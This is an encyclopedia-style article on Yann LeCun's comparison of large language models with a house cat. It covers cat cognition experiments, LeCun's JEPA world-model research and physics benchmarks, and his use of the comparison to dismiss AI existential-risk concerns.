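# Yann LeCun's comparison of large language models with a house cat

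## January 2022: what LeCun said a cat has and AI lacks

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, holds that the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems have less common sense than a house cat. He made the comparison in January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He is one of the founders of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. These networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable connection strengths. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The three also received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025 (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. Heikkilä's Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, covers his departure and his views on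 the limits of language models.

LeCun usually aims the comparison at large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. The first stage is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts hidden or future parts of its own data without human labels. LeCun wants this kind of learning to produce a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action. Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations about objects, such as that they fall when unsupported and still exist when hidden. LeCun later used the cat in debates about the dangers of AI, which also involve the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential risk. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks,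 though LeCun rejects the term. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### The interview

LeCun explained the comparison in detail in *Yann LeCun*, episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He began by saying that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system could not learn to do it properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. Teenagers start with background knowledge, so a driver beside a cliff knows in advance that turning the wheel the wrong way will send the car over the edge. A system without a world model, learning by trial and error from rewards, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times before it learned to avoid it.

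LeCun argued that babies acquire this background knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching, since they can hardly act. He proposed self-supervised learning as the machine equivalent, partly because of how much information it gives the machine to learn from. Trial-and-error learning gives the machine a single number, and only occasionally. Learning from photographs labelled with one of 1,000 categories gives it about 9.97 bits per picture (log₂ 1,000). When the machine has to predict how a video continues, it can be corrected against the entire real continuation.

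By 2022 this method had worked very well for text and hardly at all for video, and LeCun had an explanation. A network that fills in a missing word can give a score to every entry in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000 words, and those scores express its uncertainty. In "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen", only a few words score well. A video clip has no such list of possible continuations, and LeCun said that researchers had no idea how to represent them all properly. (His later design, JEPA, sidesteps the problem by predicting an encoding of the missing data and leaving the pixels alone.)

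About 21 minutes into the conversation, LeCun answered a question from Fridman about high-level human thought by saying that machines could not yet reproduce even the learning in a cat's brain. He credited cats with causal models because many of them work out how to act on the world to get what they want. He also credited them with a "fantastic model of intuitive physics", which covers the dynamics of their own bodies and of their prey, but granted that they do not reason much. He concluded that researchers should leave long-term planning and high-level cognition aside until machines can do what cats do. Later in the interview, he put basic physics first on the list of problems to solve, and whatever separates humans from other animals at number 634.

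The kind of model he had in mind has an exact form in control engineering. If s(t) is the state of a system at time t and a(t) is the action taken, the model is a function f such that

s(t + Δt) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A controller can run f forward over several imagined sequences of actions and score the state each one ends in. It then carries out the first step of the best sequence and plans again. Engineers have computed rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, mostly with equations they wrote by hand. Nobody knew how to make a machine learn f for people, water or the branches of a tree. LeCun told Fridman that his own remedy, self-supervised learning, was the "best shot", but that it was unclear whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only as far as the cat. When asked whether YouTube held enough raw data to learn to be a cat, he said he thought so, given some selection.

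LeCun was already using animals in his argument before this. In Wired's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* (2018), he agreed with critics that deep learning needed too much data, could not reason and had no common sense. He said he had been repeating this for four years, and he pointed to how animals and babies learn. MIT News also lists an undated MSNBC item that attributes to LeCun and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum the view that a rat is smarter than Google.

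LeCun's list of a cat's abilities later changed. According to the Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, "plan complex actions" and do some reasoning, and that it reasons much better than the biggest LLMs. This is partly compatible with his 2022 position, because he had already called planning with a world model a form of reasoning, and a cat that plans a jump is reasoning by that definition. But in 2022 his claim was about common sense, and he conceded that reasoning is not a cat's strength. By 2024 he was also claiming that cats reason better than LLMs, although reasoning was where language models were improving fastest.

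### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Fridman asked how much knowledge it takes to be a house cat. LeCun did not know how to measure it, but said it fits into about 800 million neurons. He multiplied that by 1,000 to get the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, which makes 0.8 trillion. In Dubai he multiplied by 2,000 instead, which makes 1.6 trillion, and compared the result with the number of parameters in an LLM, which are the values that training adjusts. According to The Observer, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4 reportedly had eight component models of 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Using the Dubai figure, GPT-4 has about as many parameters as a cat's brain has synapses, and GPT-3.5 has about a ninth as many.

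LeCun's neuron count looks low. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a 2017 comparison of eight carnivore species, reports 1,215 million neurons for the cat. Of these, 943 million are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and only 250 million are in the cerebral cortex. The counts come from dissolving brain tissue into a suspension, staining the cell nuclei and counting them under a microscope.

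The multiplier is even less certain. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* uses an estimate of about 5,800 synaptic inputs per neuron in the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. That figure gives a sense of the range, but we can't confidently apply it to the whole brain, because most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with far fewer inputs.

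| Basis | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | 800 million | 1,000 | 0.8 trillion |
| LeCun, February 2024 | 800 million | 2,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| Cortex only, at the visual-cortex figure | 250 million | 5,800 | 1.4 trillion |
| Whole brain, at the visual-cortex figure | 1,215 million | 5,800 | 7.0 trillion |

LeCun's later total is defensible as an order of magnitude, and it is close to an estimate for the cortex alone. If a network with as many connections as a cat's brain still lacks a cat's abilities, the explanation must lie in the network's design, its data or the way it learns, rather than in the number of connections.

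A match between an LLM's parameter count and a cat's synapse count would not show that the two have the same capacity. A parameter multiplies its input the same way every time, whereas a cortical synapse typically fails to pass on about half the signals that reach it. An LLM also uses its parameters for chemistry, case law and French grammar, which are no use to a cat. LeCun's argument does not really depend on the match. He would presumably say the same of a text-trained network ten times larger than any cat's brain, because he objects to what such a network learns from.

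### What cats do in experiments

People who test LeCun's comparison usually test only the machines. He said that cats "certainly" have causal models, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

Object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist out of sight, is the best-studied part of cats' intuitive physics. In the easier test, an experimenter hides a toy or some food while the cat watches. In the harder one, the experimenter puts the object in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly removes the object there and then shows the cat the empty container. The cat has to infer that the object is still behind the screen. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition*, a 2024 review, reports that cats easily pass the easier test but, in most studies, fail the harder one, although they pass versions closer to natural conditions.

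In *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025) tested 18 cats in their own homes on both kinds of problem. In 36 trials, the owner or a researcher hid a favourite toy in one of two cardboard boxes in full view. The cats found it in 16 trials (44%), but in 15 of the other 20 they made no attempt. When they did search, they found the toy in 16 of 21 trials.

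For the harder problem, the person hid the toy, blocked the cat's view with a folder and either swapped the boxes or only pretended to. The toy then came out of the box where the cat had seen it go in, or out of the other one, which seemed impossible. Human infants and dogs look longer at impossible events and explore the objects more. The cats instead approached or touched the toy's box less often in the impossible trials, in 11 of 36 compared with 24 of 36 ordinary trials. Forman and colleagues infer that the cats could tell the two events apart, but leave open whether motivation or understanding explains the puzzling direction of the difference.

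String-pulling tests count more directly against causal understanding. Experimenters gave fifteen cats strings they could pull to get food that was out of reach. All of them succeeded when there was a single string with food on the end. With two parallel strings, only one of them baited, no cat consistently chose the right one. With two crossed strings, one cat consistently chose wrongly and the other fourteen performed at chance. Success with one string fits LeCun's description of an animal that works out how to get what it wants, but it could also come from a habit of pulling strings. The two-string tests distinguish between these explanations, and in them the cats showed no sign of understanding what the string was for. Scientific American's *What's going on in your cat's head* mentions another possible reason for the failures, which is that cats may just love pulling string.

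The most favourable result comes from Saho Takagi and colleagues, in *There's no ball without noise* (2016). They tested 30 cats in Japanese cat cafes with a box that held metal balls and an electromagnet. With the magnet off, the balls rattled when the experimenter shook the box and fell out when the experimenter turned it over. With the magnet on, they did neither. The experimenters could switch the magnet between the two steps to produce a rattle with no ball, or a ball with no rattle. On the whole, the cats looked longer when the sound and the outcome did not match, and Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats use a causal rule to predict the presence of an object they cannot see.

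The biologist's blog post *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), on Why Evolution Is True, notes that after a rattle, the cats looked about as long when a ball fell out as when none did, although only the missing ball should have surprised them. A falling ball may simply interest a cat. The results are therefore decent evidence that cats connect a noise with a hidden object, but rather weaker evidence that they expect the object to fall.

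None of these experiments measures how a cat leaps onto a shelf or chases a mouse, which is where cat owners see its command of physics most clearly. LeCun's claim is strong for those skills. He has less support for saying that cats have general causal models, or that almost all of their knowledge is learned, as he told Fridman. Takagi and colleagues thought that an innate tendency to react in accordance with gravity may be common among mammals. If they are right, kittens inherit some of what they know about physics, and a machine that has to learn everything from video faces a harder task than they do.

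### The object on the table

Nearly an hour into the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun gave the example that his critics remember. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained only on text was "never going to learn about this", even if it was as powerful as a "GPT 5000" (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models). He compared the hope of getting common sense from text with the decades-long effort to write down all known facts by hand, which he called basically hopeless.

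Fridman countered that ten million written facts might give a machine a head start, as a parent's guidance does for a child. LeCun replied that the cat also knows about the table, though no one told it. When Fridman objected that cats evolved, LeCun said, "No, they learned like us."

The weak step in the argument is from what texts state to what a network can learn from them. Many stories depend on the rule about tables, even if no book states it. For example, someone wheels in a trolley and, a sentence later, pours the tea that was standing on it. A network predicts such sentences better if it has picked up the regularity. LeCun had come close to saying this 45 minutes earlier, when he explained that people can fill in the missing words about a hunt in the savannah because there is an underlying reality to refer to.

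Chatbots now routinely answer questions as simple as the one about the table. An early sign of the change came in June 2022, five months after the interview, when the blogger Scott Alexander tested similar questions in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He took prompts that the psychologist Gary Marcus had used to expose the failures of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and gave them to an advanced version of GPT-3. The prompts did not include LeCun's question, but one began with two trophies on a table and tested simple counting. Alexander argued from the results that making models larger fixes this sort of mistake.

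Alexander also tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's, in case OpenAI had added the right answers by hand. This precaution matters even more for LeCun's question because transcripts of the interview are on the web. At least one text now explains what happens to an object on a moving table, and a later model might repeat it. Answers to variations on the question, with a tray or a sled, are better evidence than answers to the original wording.

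"Never" was wrong as a prediction about what a text-trained system could say. LeCun's best reply comes from the same interview, where he describes a world model that takes actions as inputs and an agent that uses the predictions to decide what to do. A correct sentence about a table does not show that a system can do this. LeCun was still making the point about physical understanding two years later. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces a passage from March 2024 in which Fridman asks why LLMs will not lead to superhuman intelligence, and LeCun mentions the capacity to understand the physical world among the first things in his answer. A fair test of this version of his claim would have the system use a robot arm, for example, to move a table with a full glass on it.

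## June 2022 to 2026: the research meant to supply the missing ability

In June 2022, five months after the Fridman interview, LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 62-page plan for giving machines the ability he said cats have. The position paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiments. In ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared it to explaining the basic principles of rocketry: "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets."

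The plan splits an agent into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module scores how bad each state is for the agent. Part of that cost is built in and fixed, like hunger or pain, and part comes from a critic that learns to predict future cost. The other modules are a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

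To plan, the agent runs the engineers' control loop that LeCun had described to Fridman, with a learned world model as the function f. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up how bad those states are. The actor then changes the sequence until it finds one with a low total.

### The data-volume argument

LeCun wants the world model to learn mainly from video, and he defends this choice with a calculation. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a recent version. A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at about three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100, or 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. At one megabyte a second through each optic nerve, the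 child has taken in about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

In his March 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that an LLM's training text amounts to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child a fifty-fold lead in data. His later estimate no longer gives the child a lead, but he draws the same conclusion.

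Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Two successive moments of looking at a kitchen wall are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of other people's observations. Some redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns that repeat, but a terabyte of visual data and a terabyte of text still don't contain equal amounts of useful information. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn that objects fall and persist. The byte comparison shows that a child gets a great deal of experience that no text records, but it can't show that a machine needs that experience to understand objects.

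### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

If a video shows someone letting go of a pen balanced on its tip, the pen will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction. A network trained to predict the pixels of the next second, and penalized for every wrong one, does best by averaging all the possible falls, which produces a blur. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation, which is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an image, a clip or a text. The representation can record that the pen ends up lying flat and leave out which way it points.

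Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how Meta trained its second video model of this kind. They cut each clip into small blocks and hid some of them. An encoder turned the visible blocks into representations. A predictor received these, together with markers for the positions of the hidden blocks, and produced a guess at the representation of each hidden block. A second encoder processed the complete clip and supplied the right answers. Training then adjusted the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

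‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the visible part of the clip, y the complete clip, m the position markers, E and Ē the two encoders and P the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

If the encoders give every clip the same representation, prediction error easily falls to zero, but the predictions are useless. This failure is called representation collapse. Assran and colleagues guarded against it by making the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first and not using the prediction error to adjust the second encoder directly. This method works in practice, but there is limited theory to explain why.

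Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use an explicit penalty instead. Their model predicts the representation of the next video frame from the present one and an action:

ẑ(t+1) = pred(z(t), a(t))

Loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation ẑ and the actual one, z. On its own it would lead to collapse. The second term is computed over a whole batch of representations, Z, and grows when they bunch together. It measures how far their projections onto each of 1,024 random directions depart from a standard bell curve. If every such projection is a bell curve, the representations form a round cloud in all dimensions, so they cannot all be identical. The weight λ, normally 0.1, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Randall Balestriero of Brown University and LeCun had introduced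 this penalty in November 2025 in LeJEPA, a method for training image encoders. They argued that the round cloud is the best shape for later tasks.

A JEPA therefore drops details that are hard to predict, even if they are important. For example, which way the pen falls matters if there is a full glass beside it.

### Surprise at impossible events

The first good evidence that this kind of training teaches intuitive physics came from a method psychologists use on infants and Forman and Takagi used on cats. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, Meta's first video JEPA, on pairs of videos that differed only in that one showed an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network predicted the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers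 measured its surprise as the distance between that prediction and the representation of the real frames. V-JEPA passed when its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

It scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two LLMs that take in video as well as text.

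The comparison with the LLMs is indirect because they give no prediction error for video. The researchers instead asked them in words which of the two clips was impossible. A wrong answer may come from errors in reasoning about physics, in processing the video or in interpreting the question. Garrido and colleagues wrote that the results don't mean LLMs cannot acquire intuitive physics.

V-JEPA also had gaps in its physical understanding that a cat presumably does not have. In a closer analysis, Garrido and colleagues found that it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on GRASP's tests of solidity and collisions, or on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity. They suspected that the low frame rate was the cause.

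The network's results weaken the data-volume argument. A version trained on 1,289 hours of video scored highly on IntPhys, and one trained on 128 hours, less than 1% of the child's 16,000, still beat chance. Video evidently teaches some physics quickly, so the volume of a child's visual experience can't explain the difference.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video, more than sixty times what a four-year-old has seen. To enable it to plan, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as the actions. They then ran the model, without further training, on arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the recordings.

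The robot received its goal as a photograph. At each step, the system sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the representation each would produce, and kept the movements whose predicted representations were closest to that of the goal. It repeated this ten times, sampling new movements near the best ones, and then carried out the best movement. Each step took about 16 seconds of computing. This is a small-scale version of the 2022 plan, with distance from the goal as the quantity to minimize.

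In ten trials per task in each laboratory, the arm always reached the right place. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. The researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages for these pick-and-place tasks, which may explain why the scores were higher than for grasping alone. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Cosmos, a video-generating model that the researchers adapted for the purpose, failed every pick-and-place attempt in the one laboratory where they tested it, and took four minutes per movement.

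This is closer to a fair test of the table example than any conversation, because the system has to act on its predictions. But it is still far from a cat jumping onto a shelf, since the planner looked only one movement ahead and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) describes planning over several time scales, which tasks like loading a dishwasher require, as future work.

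### Harder physics tests

Meta released three new tests along with the model. One of them, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), uses a game engine to create realistic scenes with moving cameras and objects that disappear from view for longer. The videos come in sets of four. The same outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in another, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that a clip looks odd.

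| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.8% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

On the harder test, JEPA's large lead shrank to two points over Gemini, and on the easiest scenes Gemini led by 64% to 54%. Most of the models' figures are the best of about a dozen runs, so a two-point lead means little. The older test also weakens the case that only JEPA learns physics, because Cosmos, which predicts the compressed code of a system built to reconstruct images, came within two points of V-JEPA 2. A million hours of video had not closed the gap with people, which suggests the conclusion in the title of a 2025 opinion paper, *Learning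 Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*.

LLM-based systems have not clearly overtaken JEPA on these tests, though the evidence is patchy. *PhysMRV* (2026) gives separate scores for possible and impossible events when Qwen3-VL, a newer multimodal LLM, is tested on the harder part of GRASP. Asked directly, the model judged 95% of the possible events correctly but only 2% of the impossible ones, because it called nearly everything plausible. When it used a procedure that retrieves physical rules and checks the video against them, it scored 66% on possible events and 50% on impossible ones. If the two kinds of event are equally common, its overall score rises from 48% to 58%. V-JEPA scored 66%, but on the easier task of comparing two clips.

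*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports the highest score on IntPhys 2, 93.3%, for a combination of several frozen networks. These were picked one after another because they detect different violations. Selecting networks this way can inflate the score, but the result suggests that existing networks already encode much of the information the test requires. The only LLM-based systems *GEOPHYS* lists are GPT-4o and the older Gemini models, which score 52% to 56%.

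*PhysVista* (2026), a different test, asks current LLMs to pick out the physical principles that a scene violates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave exactly the right set of answers in 20.5% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 15.6%. This scoring is strict, since one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong, and Claude does much better when partial credit is given. Even so, these models write convincingly about physics but are still weak at spotting violations of it in a scene. That is roughly what LeCun would predict, though he would also have expected V-JEPA 2 to do better than it did.

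### LeWorldModel and what it leaves out

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is tiny by comparison, with 15 million parameters. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, from recordings of simulated tasks. Maes and colleagues had it push a block into position, move a cube with a robot arm, steer a two-jointed arm and navigate between two rooms. It beat DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder, on pushing the block and steering the arm. It lost narrowly on the cube and more clearly on the two rooms, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that the two-room world is too simple to fill the round cloud that the penalty pushes the model toward. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

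They also tested its surprise, measured as prediction error. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. Maes and colleagues present this as greater sensitivity to physics than to appearance. But a cube that turns from red to blue while being pushed is also impossible, and Garrido and colleagues had counted constancy of colour as part of intuitive physics.

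Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, found a more practical gap in LeWorldModel's representations. They froze the model's encoder and trained small networks, called probes, to predict physical quantities from its representations of the cube task. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and true values would mean perfect recovery. The correlation was at most 0.11 for the direction in which the gripper was turned and below 0.5 for the speed at which it opened or closed.

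A robot that doesn't register how its hand is turned will fumble, as the pen example suggests. Yan and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the encoder to match the robot's own readings of its joints and gripper, which are comparable to a cat's sense of where its paws are. This raised the correlation for direction to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the robots then did better in simulation and in reality. The change builds on JEPA, but it counts against the hope that a model will learn everything it needs by predicting what it sees.

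### A small text model against a large LLM

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, posted on 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun compare text models with each other. They start from the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. Their text JEPA's representations are closer to those of the image network DINOv2 than Qwen2.5-72B's are. The JEPA has 109 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM, is about 660 times larger. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, quotes an AI influencer who concluded from the study that LeCun was right.

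The measure uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, the researchers find the ten pictures that the image network places nearest to the picture and the ten captions that the text network places nearest to the caption. They count how many pairs appear in both lists and average the overlap. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. The text JEPA scored 0.184, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.8 neighbours out of ten, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154. Another training run with a different setting scored 0.121.

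Balestriero and LeCun attribute the advantage to the models' training objectives. An LLM learns to continue a document, so it has to encode the document's wording and style. Their JEPA learns to give two descriptions of the same scene similar representations, so it retains the scene but not the wording. The best evidence for this is a control in which the same small network, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored 0.111.

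The comparison with large LLMs is weaker because an AI captioner with access to the images wrote two of the three texts for each picture. The text JEPA received no images, but it learned from those captions, and its training data identified which texts described the same picture. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun used only the original web text and a paraphrase made without the image, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

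One problem with the measure is that its results depend on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) enlarges the collection from 1,024 items to a million and finds a weaker link between the quality of a language model and its agreement with vision models. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a cat photograph may be the only other animal, but a large one has thousands of cats, and the two networks have to agree on which are most alike. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) cites a finding that agreement holds up if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Together these results suggest that text and image networks agree much more about broad categories than about details. Balestriero and LeCun's model kept its lead on a collection of 5,000 pairs, still far fewer than a million.

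The study is decent evidence that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn how scenes resemble one another. It also seems at odds with LeCun's older claim that text leaves out the physical world, because the network in the study learned its representation of that world from text.

### AMI Labs

Balestriero and LeCun both list LeCun's company, AMI Labs, beside their universities. AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, the name Meta was already using for this research programme in June 2025. Of the JEPA studies described above, only the October one lists the company. Meta produced V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, while the LeWorldModel team listed universities, the Mila institute in Montreal and a Samsung laboratory. The October study involves no robots, and Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind the 2022 plan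 needs.

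## 2023 to 2026: the cat as an argument against AI alarm

While Meta's researchers were building these models, LeCun also began using the cat to argue that people who feared AI were worrying too soon. In May 2023 a group of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, warned that AI might cause human extinction and compared the danger to nuclear war.

People still quote LeCun's claim that cat-level and dog-level AI will have to come before human-level AI. Many trace it to a post on X from early 2023, but reprints such as Global Advisors' *Quote* (2025) give no original date. A securely dated version comes from the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June 2023. According to Citi Newsroom, LeCun repeated his objection that LLMs learn only from text, and added that an AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in ten minutes.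 He concluded that researchers were missing "something really big" needed to match even a dog's intelligence.

LeCun also told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines". Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports that he dismissed people who worried about existential risk. LeCun expected AI to match a rat's brain first. According to TechSpot, this did not alarm him because the AI would still be running in a data centre with an off switch.

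In these remarks LeCun mostly used the animals to show how far research had to go. He went further in an interview quoted by CoinGeek, calling the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design that rivals a cat's ability to learn. He made the same point in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI, resigned and called that work urgent. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reprints LeCun's reply on X that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

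### The Wall Street Journal headline

The wording "dumber than a cat" comes from a Wall Street Journal headline, "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". The article, a profile of LeCun by the paper's technology columnist Christopher Mims, appeared on 11 October 2024. Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024) reproduces the central passages. When Mims asked whether AI would soon be powerful enough to be a hazard, LeCun answered, "that's complete B.S." He repeated the list of a cat's abilities, from memory to planning, that he had given in Dubai in February, and said that the leading AI models, including Meta's, had none of them.

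*This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (Clark, 2024) also reports LeCun's explanation for why so many people thought LLMs were intelligent. He said we are used to thinking that anyone who speaks well is clever, but "you can manipulate language and not be smart". In his view, LLMs only seem to reason, because they have memorized so much that they can repeat answers they have already seen.

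The headline is not unfair, since LeCun himself had used the word "smarter" in May, but it turns a claim about certain abilities into a ranking of overall intelligence. A week later, in a lecture at Columbia University, he made a narrower claim, which Currin (2024) quotes in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*: "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat." A chatbot that does algebra is enough to dispute the headline, but disputing the Columbia version takes evidence like the robot arms and the videos of impossible events.

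### The argument in premises

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. No present AI system matches a cat in understanding the physical world and planning in it.
2. An AI that could threaten humanity would first have to pass that level.
3. So work on controlling AI that is smarter than people is premature.

LeCun has offered a good deal of evidence that AI falls short of a cat, but much less for the claim that dangerous AI must first pass the cat's level. His argument against alarm depends on that second claim. Without it, a machine's clumsiness with cups and boxes is not evidence about the harm it could do.

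If both premises are true, today's AI cannot threaten humanity. But the conclusion that nobody should prepare for later AI also requires that preparation is useless before a design exists, or that there will be plenty of time to prepare once one does. LeCun has defended both assumptions.

### Danger without a cat's abilities

In October 2024, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports discussed the headline in *AI is “dumber than a cat”*, which accepted that AI is less intelligent than a cat but treated the danger from misuse and blunders as a separate matter. Machines are often far better than people at one thing and very bad at another, and a program can help someone write malicious code or grow a pathogen without having a cat's physical skills.

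In Dubai in February 2024, LeCun said that stories about LLMs giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons had turned out to be false, the Observer reported. He said the models learn from public data and "can't really invent anything, at least today", though they might one day give more useful information than a search engine. At a Meta event that Griffin describes in *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, LeCun also said that instructions alone are not enough. Someone with the blueprint for a rocket engine, he said, would still need 50 experienced engineers, who would blow up ten engines before one worked.

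LeCun's rocket-engine reply is the stronger of the two. Growing a pathogen takes laboratory skill, much of which nobody has written down, and LeCun says text leaves out this kind of knowledge. The reply is less reassuring about a chatbot that can discuss each failed attempt with the person making it, because that is a little like having some of the engineers. His reply about public data will not hold indefinitely, as he concedes with "at least today." Both replies describe what the models of early 2024 could not do, and neither shows that a system must match a cat before it can be dangerous.

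LeCun's argument is harder to apply to attacks on computer networks. These attacks require no hands or intuitive physics, and they are carried out in code, which LLMs handle very well.

LeCun could instead use a narrower premise, that an AI would need a cat's abilities and more to take over the world. This is plausible, because a takeover would require long-term planning in a world full of people and objects. But the argument then leaves out what people might do with AI, and LeCun has never denied that they will do harm with it. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), his statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he expected bad actors to use AI for phishing and misinformation, as they had used earlier technologies. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and he did not suggest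 there that these measures should wait until AI has a cat's abilities.

### Preparing before there is a design

Leike thought the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people was urgent, even though nobody had built one. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, expressed a similar view in the Wall Street Journal profile. According to Slashdot, he hoped LeCun was right but wanted governments involved, because competition between companies would not protect the public by itself.

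According to Fortune (2023), LeCun said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers made them extremely reliable once they did. He thought regulation was equally premature and compared it to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. If builders found that a system was unsafe, he said, "you just don't build it."

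The choice of year is unlucky because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he ran one. Most people could not have known that a workable design existed, so "wait until there is a design" is a hard rule to follow. Jet engines also became safe partly because investigators studied the ones that failed, but people who fear extinction worry about a failure that nobody would be left to study. A company that decides not to build something unsafe also cannot stop a competitor from building it.

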